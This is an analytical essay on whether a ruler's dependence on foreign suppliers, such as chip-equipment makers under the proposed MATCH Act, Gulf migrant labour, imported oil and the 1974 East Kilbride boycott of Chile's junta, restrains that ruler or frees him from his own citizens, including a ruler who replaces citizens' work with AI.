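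1. Within 60 days, American officials list the equipment that no "country of concern" can make in volume at a comparable standard, and the factories they want to cut off.
2. Meanwhile they press allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls, and they brief Congress on progress within 90 days.
3. By day 150 they either certify that every ally has complied or name those that have not.
4. For the allies they name, they issue regulations that bring those countries' exports and services under American control.

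Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps and the secretaries of defense and energy agreed. An ally would have at most eight months.

The House draft would require a license for all servicing at the listed factories and direct officials to deny that license. It defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely, as well as sharing good maintenance practices. A Dutch specialist who talked a Chinese technician through a fault on a video call would count as servicing the machine.

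The draft bill is just as broad about which machines it covers. The United States usually claims control over a foreign product's export to China only if American parts make up more than 25 percent of the product's value. The bill would lower that threshold to zero. It would also cover any item containing a chip, on the presumption that the chip's designer or manufacturer used American technology, and few machines would fall outside this rule. But the bill would exempt existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern.

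According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese factories probably run more than 300 DUV machines, and Huawei's AI chips depend on those machines. Estimates of ASML's potential losses range from about $1 billion a year in service revenue to $9 billion if it lost all its Chinese sales. Supporters of the MATCH Act also appeal to fairness, since American companies have had to give up service contracts that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept.

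The bill would bind future presidents as well as allies, because a president who wanted to relax the core restrictions would need Congress to change the statute. Until now BIS has run chip controls through its own regulations, which any administration can loosen, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that existing rules already let Washington respond to allied servicing in China, so the new law may not be needed for that.

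### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government told parliament that it opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect because each country is responsible for its own export controls. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took this message to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in June 2026 (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

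Dutch objections grew sharper in the autumn. In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. He said the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

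These objections are mainly about which government gets to decide. The Netherlands already restricts ASML's exports to China and has not argued that engineers or companies should choose their own customers. Two governments are competing for authority over the same workforce, as one would expect if governments hold the power.

An ally can sometimes win such a contest. ChinaTalk gives the example of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. European governments ordered companies to resume work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, partly because the Netherlands and Japan, after years of negotiations, already accept some American claims over chip equipment.

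By December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two other bills on chip exports on December 3. According to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, he was the last lawmaker whose consent congressional leaders needed to add the three bills to the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

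By then, negotiators had softened the servicing clause from a ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. This is better for ASML, but it might increase Washington's leverage, because officials can grant permission, delay it or trade it for something else, while a ban leaves them nothing to bargain with. They would also decide, case by case, whether a Dutch company's engineers could repair the machines it made.

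### Lobbying and delay

The best reply is that suppliers help write the rules they obey. The softer servicing clause was a limited win for toolmakers, and Nvidia won a larger one in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it, but Congress dropped it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. Senator Jim Banks, who had led the effort to pass it, later complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

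A supplier that delays a rule by a year gives its customers another year to stock up, which can matter as much as a concession. IO+ reported that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, while governments were still arguing over what to restrict.

Defenders of this view can fairly point out that Nvidia won in 2025 with the president on its side. A year later, President Trump was saying that China should not have Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Scott agreed to include in the defense bill a measure banning their sale there for at least 18 months. Nvidia may have decided the outcome when the government was divided, but it has not shown that it can beat a united one. Two episodes are weak evidence, however, and Nvidia's standing in Washington had also suffered for other reasons, including a scandal around its chief executive.

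These companies were also lobbying for permission to keep selling, and that kind of influence could help a ruler who depended on them. Hirschman counted the groups that profit from trade among the reasons a dependent country gives in to its trading partner. ASML got about a third of its 2025 revenue from China, which gives China some influence over the Dutch government. A company's ability to weaken an order to stop supplying a ruler is not evidence that it would choose to stop without an order.

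The view goes too far if it claims that companies and workers have no power. Export controls forbid sales but rarely force a company to make one. Where governments have given no order, ASML can turn down a customer and an engineer can resign. Governments can sometimes override a refusal, as the Europeans did in 1982, but they would have to notice it and care. The evidence supports the narrower claim that when a government takes a clear position, its suppliers usually have to follow.

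### Whose aims the leverage serves

If governments hold the leverage, they will use it for their own purposes, which may not include protecting democracy in another country. The opening section of the House draft of the MATCH Act explains its purposes in terms of military affairs, the balance of power and America's advantage in semiconductors. The draft lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern and lets the secretary of state add others under American arms restrictions. The controls on an ally's exports can end once that ally adopts equivalent ones, and the act lapses after five years. None of the draft's provisions depends on how a country's leaders took office, and the same is true of the controls already in force.

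Officials sometimes mention repression. In 2022 an assistant secretary of commerce said China used its AI capabilities to surveil its own citizens as well as to modernize its military. But BIS set its limits in nanometers and layers of memory, so they could cover a factory that made memory chips for phones and might not affect a police force that used older chips.

The same tools could therefore punish the wrong governments. A general who overthrew an elected government but hosted American bases might keep receiving chips, while an elected government that sided with China might lose them. Access to chips can also depend on money. According to IO+, Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and it could make a similar deal over sales to someone who had seized power illegally.

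If only governments hold this power, citizens resisting a power grab have to persuade different people. Galtung's chain would run to ministers, legislators and export officials in Washington or The Hague, and a chip engineer's sympathy would matter about as much as any other voter's. Winning over a government takes longer than winning over a sympathetic workplace, but it is far more powerful because one order can bind every company in the country and sometimes companies abroad.

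The United States is a special case because it controls so many of the hubs. A president who took power unlawfully would also control BIS. The MATCH Act would make it harder for that president to loosen export controls on China, but not to impose new ones on other countries. If a foreign government condemned the takeover, the president could try to order US persons everywhere to stop servicing that country's chip factories. American engineers who sympathized with the foreign government would then have much the same choices as those working in Chinese factories had in 2022.

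## The case that relying on foreigners frees a ruler from citizens

On the third view, relying on foreigners frees a ruler from more restraint at home than it imposes from abroad. A ruler who buys work abroad often no longer needs citizens to do it. Citizens can vote him out, go on strike or revolt, while a foreign supplier can at most stop supplying him. The first two views instead treat foreign dependence as an additional restraint and disagree about who controls it.

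The monarchies of the Persian Gulf have gone furthest in relying on foreigners for ordinary labor. Hanieh's *Capital, Labor, and State* (2015) reported that in the mid-2010s foreigners made up about 70 percent of employed people across the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council, and 93 to 94 percent in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Citizens of these states have little say in who governs them, and several scholars have argued that this is connected to the reliance on foreign workers.

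### Cheaper concessions

In *Toward an Alternative Explanation for the Resource Curse* (2011), the political scientists David Bearce and Jennifer Laks Hutnick argued that imported labor makes rulers less dependent on their citizens. They offered this as an alternative explanation for the political resource curse, the supposed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to stay autocratic. The usual explanation is that a government with oil income can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large police force.

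The argument starts from a model of democratization by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A small elite rules, and now and then citizens are organized well enough to threaten a revolt. The elite can use force, share some of its wealth or give up power. It loses least by sharing wealth, if citizens accept the offer, but they have reason to distrust it because the elite can stop paying once the threat has passed. Elections are a more believable promise because they let citizens set taxes and spending themselves. The elite therefore concedes democracy only when using force would leave it worse off and citizens would reject any handout it can afford.

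Bearce and Hutnick added that immigration makes handouts easier, so an autocrat can satisfy citizens more often without sharing power. Many resource-rich countries have too few workers and recruit abroad, so oil could appear to cause autocracy when much of the effect comes from imported labor.

Bearce and Hutnick's statistical results fit this account. Countries with more net immigration per person were less likely to democratize in later periods, and once they controlled for immigration, the standard measures of resource wealth lost statistical significance. The second result is weaker than it appears, because if oil wealth attracts the migrants, controlling for immigration removes part of oil's own effect.

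In a hypothetical country of a million citizens, all of them workers, the ruler has $8 billion a year of oil income to spend on keeping them quiet. Each citizen expects to gain $20,000 a year if the ruler falls. They put the chance of overthrowing him at 60 percent, because a general strike would stop the whole economy. Each will therefore stay quiet for 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000 a year. Paying all of them would cost $12 billion a year, $4 billion more than the ruler has, so he must share power or use force.

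He then admits two million foreign workers. After wages and other costs, each earns him $5,000 a year, or $10 billion in total. Competition from them lowers every citizen's wage by $3,000, and he compensates each citizen in full.

| Invented figures, per year | Citizens do all the work | Foreigners join, citizens as strong as before | Foreigners join, citizens weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance of overthrowing the ruler | 60% | 60% | 20% |
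| Payment each citizen requires to stay quiet | $12,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Compensation for lower wages | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of appeasing all citizens | $12 billion | $15 billion | $7 billion |
| Ruler's income | $8 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Left over | −$4 billion | $3 billion | $11 billion |

If citizens keep their bargaining power, appeasing them costs more than it used to, but the ruler can now afford it. Bearce and Hutnick emphasized this effect. The last column adds the loss of bargaining power that Sharp's theory would predict. Citizens now do only a third of the work, so their strikes do less damage and they settle for less.

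### Turning citizens into supporters

In the example, citizens put up with foreign workers because the ruler pays them to. In *The Political Economy of Migration Policies in Oil-rich Gulf Countries*, Mehlum and Østenstad (2013) worked out when citizens would actually want more foreign workers.

In the model, oil pays for all imports, and everyone in the country works on things that have to be produced locally, such as buildings and services. Citizens live on wages, business profits, oil money or a mixture. More migrants mean lower wages, higher profits in real terms and cheaper services. When migrants send money home, the country has less foreign currency, which pushes local prices down further. This helps people with oil money and hurts people with wages or profits. Workers therefore want few migrants, business owners want many who spend their pay locally, and the king, who lives on oil,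 wants many who send their pay home.

A citizen gains from further migration only if

w / y < αβ

where w is the citizen's wage, y is their total income, α is the share of spending that goes on local goods and services, and β is the percentage by which local output rises when the workforce grows by 1 percent. The king can get a worker below this threshold by adding oil money to the worker's income. The amount he has to add is at least

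z = w × (1 − αβ) / αβ

If α is 1/2 and β is 2/3, then αβ is 1/3 and the payment is twice the wage. A citizen who earns $15,000 would need $30,000 of oil money before welcoming more migrants. That is a large sum, but it shrinks as migration pushes wages down. In the model, a citizen with any income besides wages will prefer more migrants once enough have arrived. Mehlum and Østenstad conceded that this works only for citizens with a fair amount of other income, because migrants will not work for almost nothing.

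In the published version, which has the same title, Mehlum and Østenstad (2016) had the ruler choose migration policy and the distribution of oil money together, to keep enough support to stay in power. That year they also wrote a chapter with Karl Ove Moene, *Guest workers as a barrier to democratization in oil-rich countries*, for a book on oil states.

The working paper also suggests that business owners who rely on migrant workers might side with a king they have no special love for, because they fear that a democracy run by citizen workers would expel those migrants. But Mehlum and Østenstad did not think democracy would always have this result. If every citizen received a share of the oil money, voters might invite even more short-term migrants.

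They compared Kuwait with the UAE, drawing on work by the political scientist Michael Herb. Kuwait then had a parliament with some influence, most citizens held oil-subsidized government jobs, and migration was not contentious. In the UAE, where the ruling families were also the main shareholders in private business, ordinary citizens got less of the oil money, and surveys found widespread concern about the number of foreigners. This contrast matches the model's prediction, though two countries are weak evidence.

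### Whether the workers or the money came first

Migrants and autocracy could also be correlated because causation runs the other way. *Tyrants and Migrants* (2017) compares policies toward low-skilled immigrants in 13 relatively wealthy autocracies after the Second World War. It argues that a ruler with oil income gives some of it to citizens, who then have less reason to take badly paid jobs. The state recruits foreigners to fill those jobs. A ruler without such income can't afford the handouts, so he restricts immigration and lets citizens earn wages instead. If that is right, guest workers are a sign that a ruler could already buy off his citizens, and a poorer ruler would not become as free of his citizens by admitting foreign workers.

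Other researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. If they are right, Bearce and Hutnick explained a pattern that does not exist, although their finding about immigration could still hold.

Two studies suggest that none of this happens in democracies, the most relevant case for power grabs. Hale (2019), in *The Impact of Immigration on Democratic Institutions*, studied the years 1990 to 2011 and found no evidence that immigration lowered the democracy scores of more democratic countries, though it was associated with smaller improvements in more authoritarian ones. Caselli and Tesei (2015) found something similar for sudden gains in resource income, which made moderately entrenched autocracies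 harsher and had no effect on democracies. Foreign labor may help a ruler who has already escaped elections to stay in power, but there is much less reason to think that it helps an elected leader escape them.

The evidence on strikes and protest gives the third view more support. Almarri (2021), in *The Impact of Foreign Workers on Democratization in Oil Countries*, argued that general strikes and other mass movements are very unlikely in oil states that import cheap labor. Oil states with a native working class are more prone to such movements in an economic crisis, and their rulers survive by co-opting poorer citizens. Hanieh thought one of the main reasons the Gulf's labor system developed as it did was to block a labor movement of citizens who might challenge the monarchies.

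### From coal to oil

Timothy Mitchell made a similar argument about energy that covers more than a century and includes democracies. In *Carbon democracy* (2009), an article he later expanded into a book, he argued that coal gave European and American workers power over their governments and that the move to oil weakened that power.

Coal came from a few coalfields and traveled by rail and canal to the factories, cities and power stations that burned it. Many workers had to gather at the main junctions, and if they stopped work, the places supplied through those junctions ran short of coal. Miners were also unusually independent. They often worked underground in pairs, with little supervision, and went on strike to defend that freedom as well as their pay. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for workers in major industries.

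After a wave of mining strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line on labor and backed reforms. By the 1920s, miners, railway workers and dockers had formed alliances that could shut down a country's energy supply. Mitchell argued that industrialists and their political allies accepted welfare programs and universal suffrage partly because this threat was so hard to fight.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, because underground pressure drives it to the surface. Oil workers were above ground, where managers could watch them, and pipelines and pumping stations replaced many railway workers. Oil was also easier to ship. From the 1920s, 60 to 80 percent of it crossed borders, while coal's share settled at about 15 percent. Tankers could change destination at sea, so buyers could respond to a strike at one oilfield by buying from another. Mitchell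 compared coal's routes to a tree with one trunk, and oil's to an electrical grid, where energy can flow around a blockage.

After the Second World War, American planners helped Western Europe switch from coal to Middle Eastern oil. They sent scarce steel to build a pipeline across Arabia, and Marshall Plan money paid for oil while Europe put off rebuilding its coalfields. According to Mitchell, officials justified this partly as a way to break the political power of European miners. If so, governments deliberately used foreign supplies to reduce their dependence on their own workers.

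Oil workers abroad did try to use their position in the supply chain. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided, and held it for two weeks. The British-controlled company surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. The strikers then marched toward Baghdad, but police trapped them at Fallujah. In 1956 Saudi oil workers held a general strike for a constitution and the right to form unions and political parties. The American-owned oil company Aramco identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them. These workers were trying to change how their own countries were run, so even if they had won, voters in Britain or France would have gained no new power over their governments.

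### Objections to the coal story

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz denies that a transition from coal to oil took place. According to The Pensive Quill (2025), he argues that the two fuels grew together. Cars, pipelines and drilling equipment required steel from coal-fired furnaces, while huge open-cast coal mines ran on oil. If there was no transition, the claim that it reshaped labor's power cannot be right.

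This objection is strong against any claim that the world gave up coal, but Mitchell's argument doesn't depend on that claim. European miners could lose leverage even while global coal use rose, if their own governments had other sources of energy. The British evidence is mixed. A miners' dispute helped bring down Edward Heath's government in 1974, long after the Marshall Plan. Ten years later, Margaret Thatcher's government outlasted a strike of almost a year, partly because power stations could burn oil instead.

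It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from foreign supply and how much from machinery. Energy Humanities' *Carbon Democracy* notes that the miners Mitchell describes had power because they worked before strip mining, when digging coal took millions of people. Excavators would have reduced their numbers even if Europe had imported no oil.

Labban's *Book Review* of Mitchell's 2011 book is the most thorough criticism. Labban accused Mitchell of letting the physical properties of fuels determine politics while denying doing so. He also thought Mitchell used "democracy" in two senses, linking coal to workers making effective demands for equality and oil to governments managing people by consent. Labban found it strange, too, that Mitchell thought workers could hardly disrupt oil supplies when governments and oil companies repeatedly did.

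That last criticism may be the most useful one here. Oil companies held back production for decades and governments nationalized oilfields, so the move to oil took the power to cut off supply from large groups of workers but left it with companies and states. A ruler could likewise become both freer from his own citizens and more exposed to a foreign government, which would make the second and third views both true.

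### Workers inside and outside the ruler's country

A ruler may need the work of both a foreign construction worker in Doha and a foreign engineer in Hsinchu, the Taiwanese city where TSMC has its headquarters, but only the construction worker lives under that ruler's police. The Gulf states' *kafala* visa system ties migrants to one sponsor and prevents them from seeking work elsewhere. Hanieh adds that the law stops migrants from organizing and lets the authorities arrest and deport them for labor protests. After Dubai's property bubble burst, the UAE deported workers to soften its economic crisis. Thiollet, in *Managing migrant labour in the Gulf*, traces the practice of keeping migrants temporary and denying them social and economic rights back to colonial times.

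Citizens take part in this control. The state lets them sponsor migrants, and some make money by selling permits, so they have a stake in the system and a reason to stay on good terms with the ruling family. Importing chips does not give citizens a similar role.

A foreign ruler has no such hold over an engineer in Hsinchu, or in Veldhoven, the Dutch town where ASML is based, though he has more over foreign technicians who work at plants in his country. Gulf rulers replaced citizens who might refuse to work, and the foreigners they brought in could seldom risk refusing. A ruler who replaces citizens with AI systems depends on engineers abroad whom he cannot punish, so we can infer little about how they would behave from the obedience of foreign workers in the Gulf.

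Relying on foreigners can weaken citizens' leverage over a ruler even if the foreigners live abroad. A strike by tax clerks puts little pressure on a ruler if software can do their jobs, whether the chips were made in Taiwan or at home. AI might even go further than the Gulf model of relying on migrant workers, because migrants need housing, food and policing, and have sometimes gone on strike despite the risks.

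Bearce and Hutnick's claim about cheaper concessions is less secure. In the invented country, the ruler kept $10 billion a year from the foreigners' work because migrants had little bargaining power and he could hold their wages down. Suppose AI systems now do the same work on chips from a company with no serious competitor, and the company raises its prices until it takes $8 billion of that gain. The ruler then has only $10 billion in total left to spend. He can still pay the $7 billion that weak citizens would accept, but not the $15 billion that strong ones would demand. With a powerful foreign supplier, the ruler's freedom depends mainly on how much automation has weakened his citizens.

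A ruler also has to find the money to buy the chips. Gulf rulers hire foreigners with oil income that citizens do little to produce, which is an assumption of Mehlum and Østenstad's model. Most governments would have to pay for chips out of taxes or export earnings, which still come largely from citizens' work. Their rulers will depend on citizens until AI systems produce enough taxable income to replace the income from that work. In *Tyrants and Migrants*, too, the rulers who could do without citizens' labor were those who already had an independent income.

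The political logic of the Mehlum and Østenstad model could still apply to AI. Citizens who live mostly on wages have reason to resist automation, but those who live mostly on a government dividend gain when it makes services cheaper, much as Gulf citizens with oil money gain from migrants. A ruler who shared enough of the income from AI might win voluntary support for a system that left citizens with no means of removing him. As in the Gulf, the payments would last only as long as he wanted to make them or was afraid to stop.

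Mitchell's comparison of a tree with a grid counts against the third view, because the chip supply chain looks more like coal's than oil's. A buyer cut off by TSMC or ASML can't get the same product from somewhere else, as oil buyers could by tanker. By his reasoning, the people who work at those firms should have more power than oil workers did. But miners were pressing their own governments, and they and their families shared in the votes and pensions that followed. An engineer in Hsinchu who stops work over pay does nothing for citizens of the country that buys the chips, just as the strikers at K3 did nothing for voters in Britain.

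The workers who keep a country's data centers running might have some of the leverage that miners once had. Data centers need a great deal of electricity at a few sites, and the people who run the power stations and repair the cooling systems usually live in the same country as the machines. A ruler can arrest them, but they share the grievances of other citizens, and it takes only a few of them to stop a data center. If he rents computing power from data centers abroad, he no longer needs these workers, but the foreign company that owns the machines can cut off his access.

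## Whether workers and firms refuse to serve foreign rulers

Strikers usually want something for themselves, such as higher pay. Foreign workers could restrain a ruler on their own initiative only if some of them would stop work for the sake of people in another country. Workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, did this in 1974, when they refused to repair jet engines for the military government that had seized power in Chile six months earlier. This is the closest historical match to the argument about AI hardware, because the new rulers needed a scarce foreign skill and the workers objected to a power grab.

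### The engines at East Kilbride

On September 11, 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. British-built Hawker Hunter jets fired rockets into the presidential palace, and Allende died there. Rolls-Royce made the Hunters' Avon engines and overhauled them at East Kilbride, where about 3,000 people worked.

*No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* (Jones, 2014) gives the fullest account of what followed. Mechanics could not repair this kind of Avon in sections, so they had to strip the whole engine, clean and inspect every part and rebuild it, which took a lot of skilled labor. According to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet*, no other plant in the world still serviced the Hunter's engines. That may be slightly too strong, since there was talk in 1974 of a Rolls-Royce subsidiary in Brazil taking over the contract. But Chile was looking for another supplier that May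 and had not found one, so the plant was a chokepoint at the time.

The factory was also unusually well organized. Everyone on the shop floor belonged to a union. Each section elected shop stewards, who represented their colleagues while doing ordinary jobs, and a works committee of seven sat above the 100 or so stewards. Three days after the coup, the stewards passed a motion condemning it. Robert Somerville, a Communist, proposed the motion, and a steward with right-wing views seconded it. Somerville thought this had united the workforce.

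The motion had no practical effect until March 1974, when an inspector named Bob Fulton picked up the card for his next job and saw that the engine was Chilean. Fulton, a churchgoer, refused to touch it on Christian grounds. The men later told The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper, that a colleague wrote "black", union slang for work that members will not do, on the main components, and the fitters left them alone. The works committee backed the men because the stewards had already condemned the coup. Local Communists stayed in the background so that nobody could dismiss the boycott as a party plot.

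Managers responded mildly. They warned that Chile might sue and that bad publicity could lead to lost orders and jobs, but nobody lost pay or faced punishment. The boycott cost the company little, because the Chilean contract was worth only £70,000 a year and the workers set the eight Chilean engines aside so that other repairs could continue. The state also owned Rolls-Royce at the time, which made managers wary of a political fight.

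Britain's new Labour government was divided. It banned new arms contracts with Chile but decided to honor existing ones, including those for two frigates and two submarines. Ministers feared that Chile might otherwise withhold its copper, which made up about 30 percent of Britain's copper imports. In May the prime minister, Harold Wilson, announced an end to the overhauls and the supply of spare parts, and Rolls-Royce began to negotiate an end to the contract, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament. But the government also asked union leaders to get the engines already in the factory finished, because it thought those engines were delaying the end of the contract.

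The engineers' national union had endorsed the boycott in May, two months after it began. In September it changed its mind and ordered its East Kilbride members to do the work. Stewards who disobeyed risked losing their union credentials. Some workers still refused, and others put the engines back together with loose bolts. The engines then sat in crates in the factory yard, unprotected from rust.

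From then on the boycott relied mainly on transport workers, who refused to move the crates. In 1975 the government withdrew the export licenses, citing further atrocities in Chile. Soon afterward someone secretly moved four of the engines to a warehouse in nearby Paisley, and Jones reports they eventually reached Chile.

### The removal of the last four

By mid-June 1978 a Scottish court had ruled that Chile was entitled to the remaining four engines. Robert Adley, a Conservative member of Parliament, accused the government of "international banditry" for keeping them (Hansard, 1978). In another Hansard entry, the trade secretary explained that Chile still could not take the engines home because British rules required a license to export any aircraft engine, whoever owned it. A minister had told the House of Lords that the government was using its influence with the unions to get the engines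 released (Hansard, June 1978).

The government granted the license on July 20. A minister then told the Lords that the rest was up to Chile, Rolls-Royce and the courts (Hansard, July 1978). The Times reported that one minister had suggested sending troops to fetch the engines and that the defense secretary opposed the idea. He told Parliament on July 31 that he had no plans to use the armed services (Hansard).

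The workers' lawyers advised them that they could lose their jobs for refusing to move an engine, but that picketing might count as contempt of court and send them to prison. In August a meeting of 1,500 workers voted unanimously not to help remove the engines, and their leaders said they would not break the law. Before dawn on August 26, while the factory was almost empty for its annual holiday, trucks with false license plates arrived with a sheriff and a court order and took the engines away.

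Chile got its engines 37 days after the British government licensed their export. The workers had kept them for more than four years, but for the last three of those years the government was also unwilling to let the engines leave. Once ministers and a court sided with Chile, the workers could not keep the engines without breaking the law. This fits the view that a government can usually override its suppliers when it takes a clear position.

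But the workers also influenced government policy. Their refusal led the national union to extend its ban from warships to aircraft, which contributed to a revolt inside the Labour Party. The Chile Solidarity Campaign, a British pressure group, credited the boycott with ending the service contract. The group was an interested party and may have exaggerated, and many Labour politicians already wanted to stop arming Chile. If it was even partly right, the workers had more effect by changing British policy than by holding on to eight engines.

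### Whether the boycott grounded the air force

The boycott is famous today largely because of *Nae Pasaran*, a 2018 documentary by Felipe Bustos Sierra, the son of a Chilean exile. *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (Bustos Sierra, 2015) made the best-known claim about the boycott's effects, and the Scottish Trades Union Congress (STUC) still says the workers grounded half of the air force. Jacobin says they grounded most of it for years. According to The Herald, a Chilean general admits in the film that for a time the regime had no planes that could fly.

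The general's testimony deserves some weight, because a former officer has little reason to flatter the regime's opponents. But he was recalling events from about four decades earlier, and the documents from the time are more cautious. On May 30, 1974, the American embassy in Santiago reported that Chile's spare Hunter engines would run out by the end of June and warned that the whole fleet might be out of action by the end of the year, according to the US State Department's *Sale of A-4 Aircraft in Latin America* (1974). *Chile*, a collection of articles about the Allende years and their aftermath, includes a similar warning of a "virtual standdown" of the fighters.

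Both warnings were forecasts, and both blamed the British government's restrictions rather than the workers. The article in *Chile* also favored American arms sales to the junta, so its author had a reason to make the shortage sound severe.

The number of engines gives a rough check on the claim. A Hunter has one engine, so eight engines in Scotland could keep at most eight planes on the ground, and fewer if Chile had spares. Estimates of the fleet vary:

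| Estimate of Chile's Hunters | Aircraft | Share that eight engines would power | Share that four engines would power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chile*, for the mid-1970s | 18 | 44% | 22% |
| Aviacionline's *El definitivo retiro del Hawker Hunter*, all that arrived | 21 | 38% | 19% |
| History of War's *Hawker Hunter Mark 71*, all single-seaters bought | 34 | 24% | 12% |

Missing eight engines would have grounded nearly half the Hunters only on the lowest estimate, and only until four of the engines went back to Chile. The Hunters were also only part of the Chilean air force, which received six more of them from England in 1974, according to the Fuerza Aérea de Chile's *46 Años de la Operación Atlante* (2020).

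The true effect may have been larger than these percentages. Every engine in the fleet would eventually need an overhaul, so losing the repair service could ground planes whose engines had never left Chile. The boycott and the government's ban both cut off that service, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Some Hunters probably could not fly for part of the period, and the workers deserve some of the credit, but the evidence does not support the claim of "half the air force for four years".

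In December 1973, three months before the boycott, Chile's air force chief told the American manufacturer Northrop that he intended to buy 18 F-5 fighters, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 303 From the Embassy in Chile to the Department of State*. By 1976 American officials were arranging $9 million of spare parts for the air force, which Senator Hubert Humphrey, a critic of the deal, accepted as a logical extension of the F-5 sales (US State Department's *Telegram 158555/Tosec 170316 From the Department of State*). Chile also kept flying its Hunters, which Aviacionline calls the country's main strike aircraft until the mid-1990s.

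The junta ruled until 1990, sixteen years after Fulton put down the card. The Hunters had helped it take power, but it relied on soldiers and secret police to stay there. The article in *Chile* described the British equipment as essential for deterring an attack by Peru. The workers were protesting against the junta's treatment of Chileans, but what they withheld mattered more for its defense against Peru. Refusing to supply chips for police surveillance would affect a ruler's control at home more directly.

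The boycott also encouraged the junta's opponents. Exiled Chilean trade unionists called it one of the most powerful symbols of international solidarity. Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group, says that such actions gave the resistance inside Chile confidence, but that the regime's newspapers presented the actions as part of a Marxist conspiracy against the country. A ruler accused of stealing power might welcome evidence that foreigners are plotting against him.

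### Shipyards and docks

In May 1974, during the East Kilbride boycott, about 500 engineers at the Scott Lithgow shipyard in Greenock voted to keep building two submarines for the Chilean navy. They belonged to the same union as the East Kilbride engineers, and its leaders had told them to stop. Trade unionists at the yard had boycotted the launch ceremony two weeks after the coup. But a ship occupies a yard for months or years, so refusing to build the submarines would have left hundreds of the engineers without work. One of their stewards gave this as a reason for continuing, along with loyalty to the company.

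Jones concluded from this contrast that what the workers stood to lose mattered most. Workers also needed something Chilean within reach to boycott, strong convictions and a union that would tolerate action from below, but these were rarely enough if refusing threatened their jobs. The two workplaces differed in other ways, and East Kilbride was exceptionally well organized, but the comparison is still useful because the union, the regime and the month were the same.

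She found one clear exception, in 1975 and 1976, when about 600 unemployed seamen in Liverpool turned down jobs on the ships of a company that traded with Chile. They gave up wages they badly needed, and most eventually had to sail. In the meantime, other seamen kept the trade going.

Liverpool's dockworkers announced a boycott of all Chilean goods in the month of the coup. Workers' Liberty reports that they applied it only some of the time, though they once held up a ship carrying fruit for ten days and in April 1978 refused to unload any Chilean food. As at East Kilbride, workers made the decision, and they were responding to a ruler's conduct in his own country. Neither boycott stopped Chile's trade with Britain.

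Dockworkers have also refused to handle arms for foreign wars. In 1920 a group in East London refused to load weapons for Poland's war against Soviet Russia, and the ship eventually sailed without them. More recently, transport unions in countries including Belgium and India refused to handle arms bound for Israel, according to Tribune's *Hands Across the Sea*, though Israel continued to receive weapons by other routes. These workers objected to what governments were doing to other peoples, not to how those governments had come to power. Arms shipments are also easier to refuse than most of what rulers buy abroad, because dockworkers can see what the arms are for and need to refuse only one load.

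### When managers decide

Companies sometimes withdraw under pressure from their staff, but managers choose the terms. In 1970 two employees of the American camera company Polaroid, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled where Black people could live and work. They demanded that Polaroid leave the country and called for a boycott of its products. Polaroid promised to stop selling to the South African government but kept its local distributor, and it fired Hunter. In 1977, after evidence emerged that the distributor had secretly kept selling to the government, Polaroid ended the relationship. The campaign opposed a government's treatment of its own people, and it took seven years to achieve what the employees had asked for, while apartheid lasted into the 1990s.

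In a more recent case, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry in September 2025, after journalists reported that Israeli military intelligence was using the company's servers to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Some employees had been protesting against Microsoft's work for Israel for more than a year, and the company had fired several of them. Managers made the decision within weeks of the press reports. The dispute concerned surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, not a seizure of power by the Israeli government. These Palestinians live under varying degrees of Israeli control but cannot vote in Israeli elections, so the case falls somewhere between a government's conduct at home and its conduct abroad.

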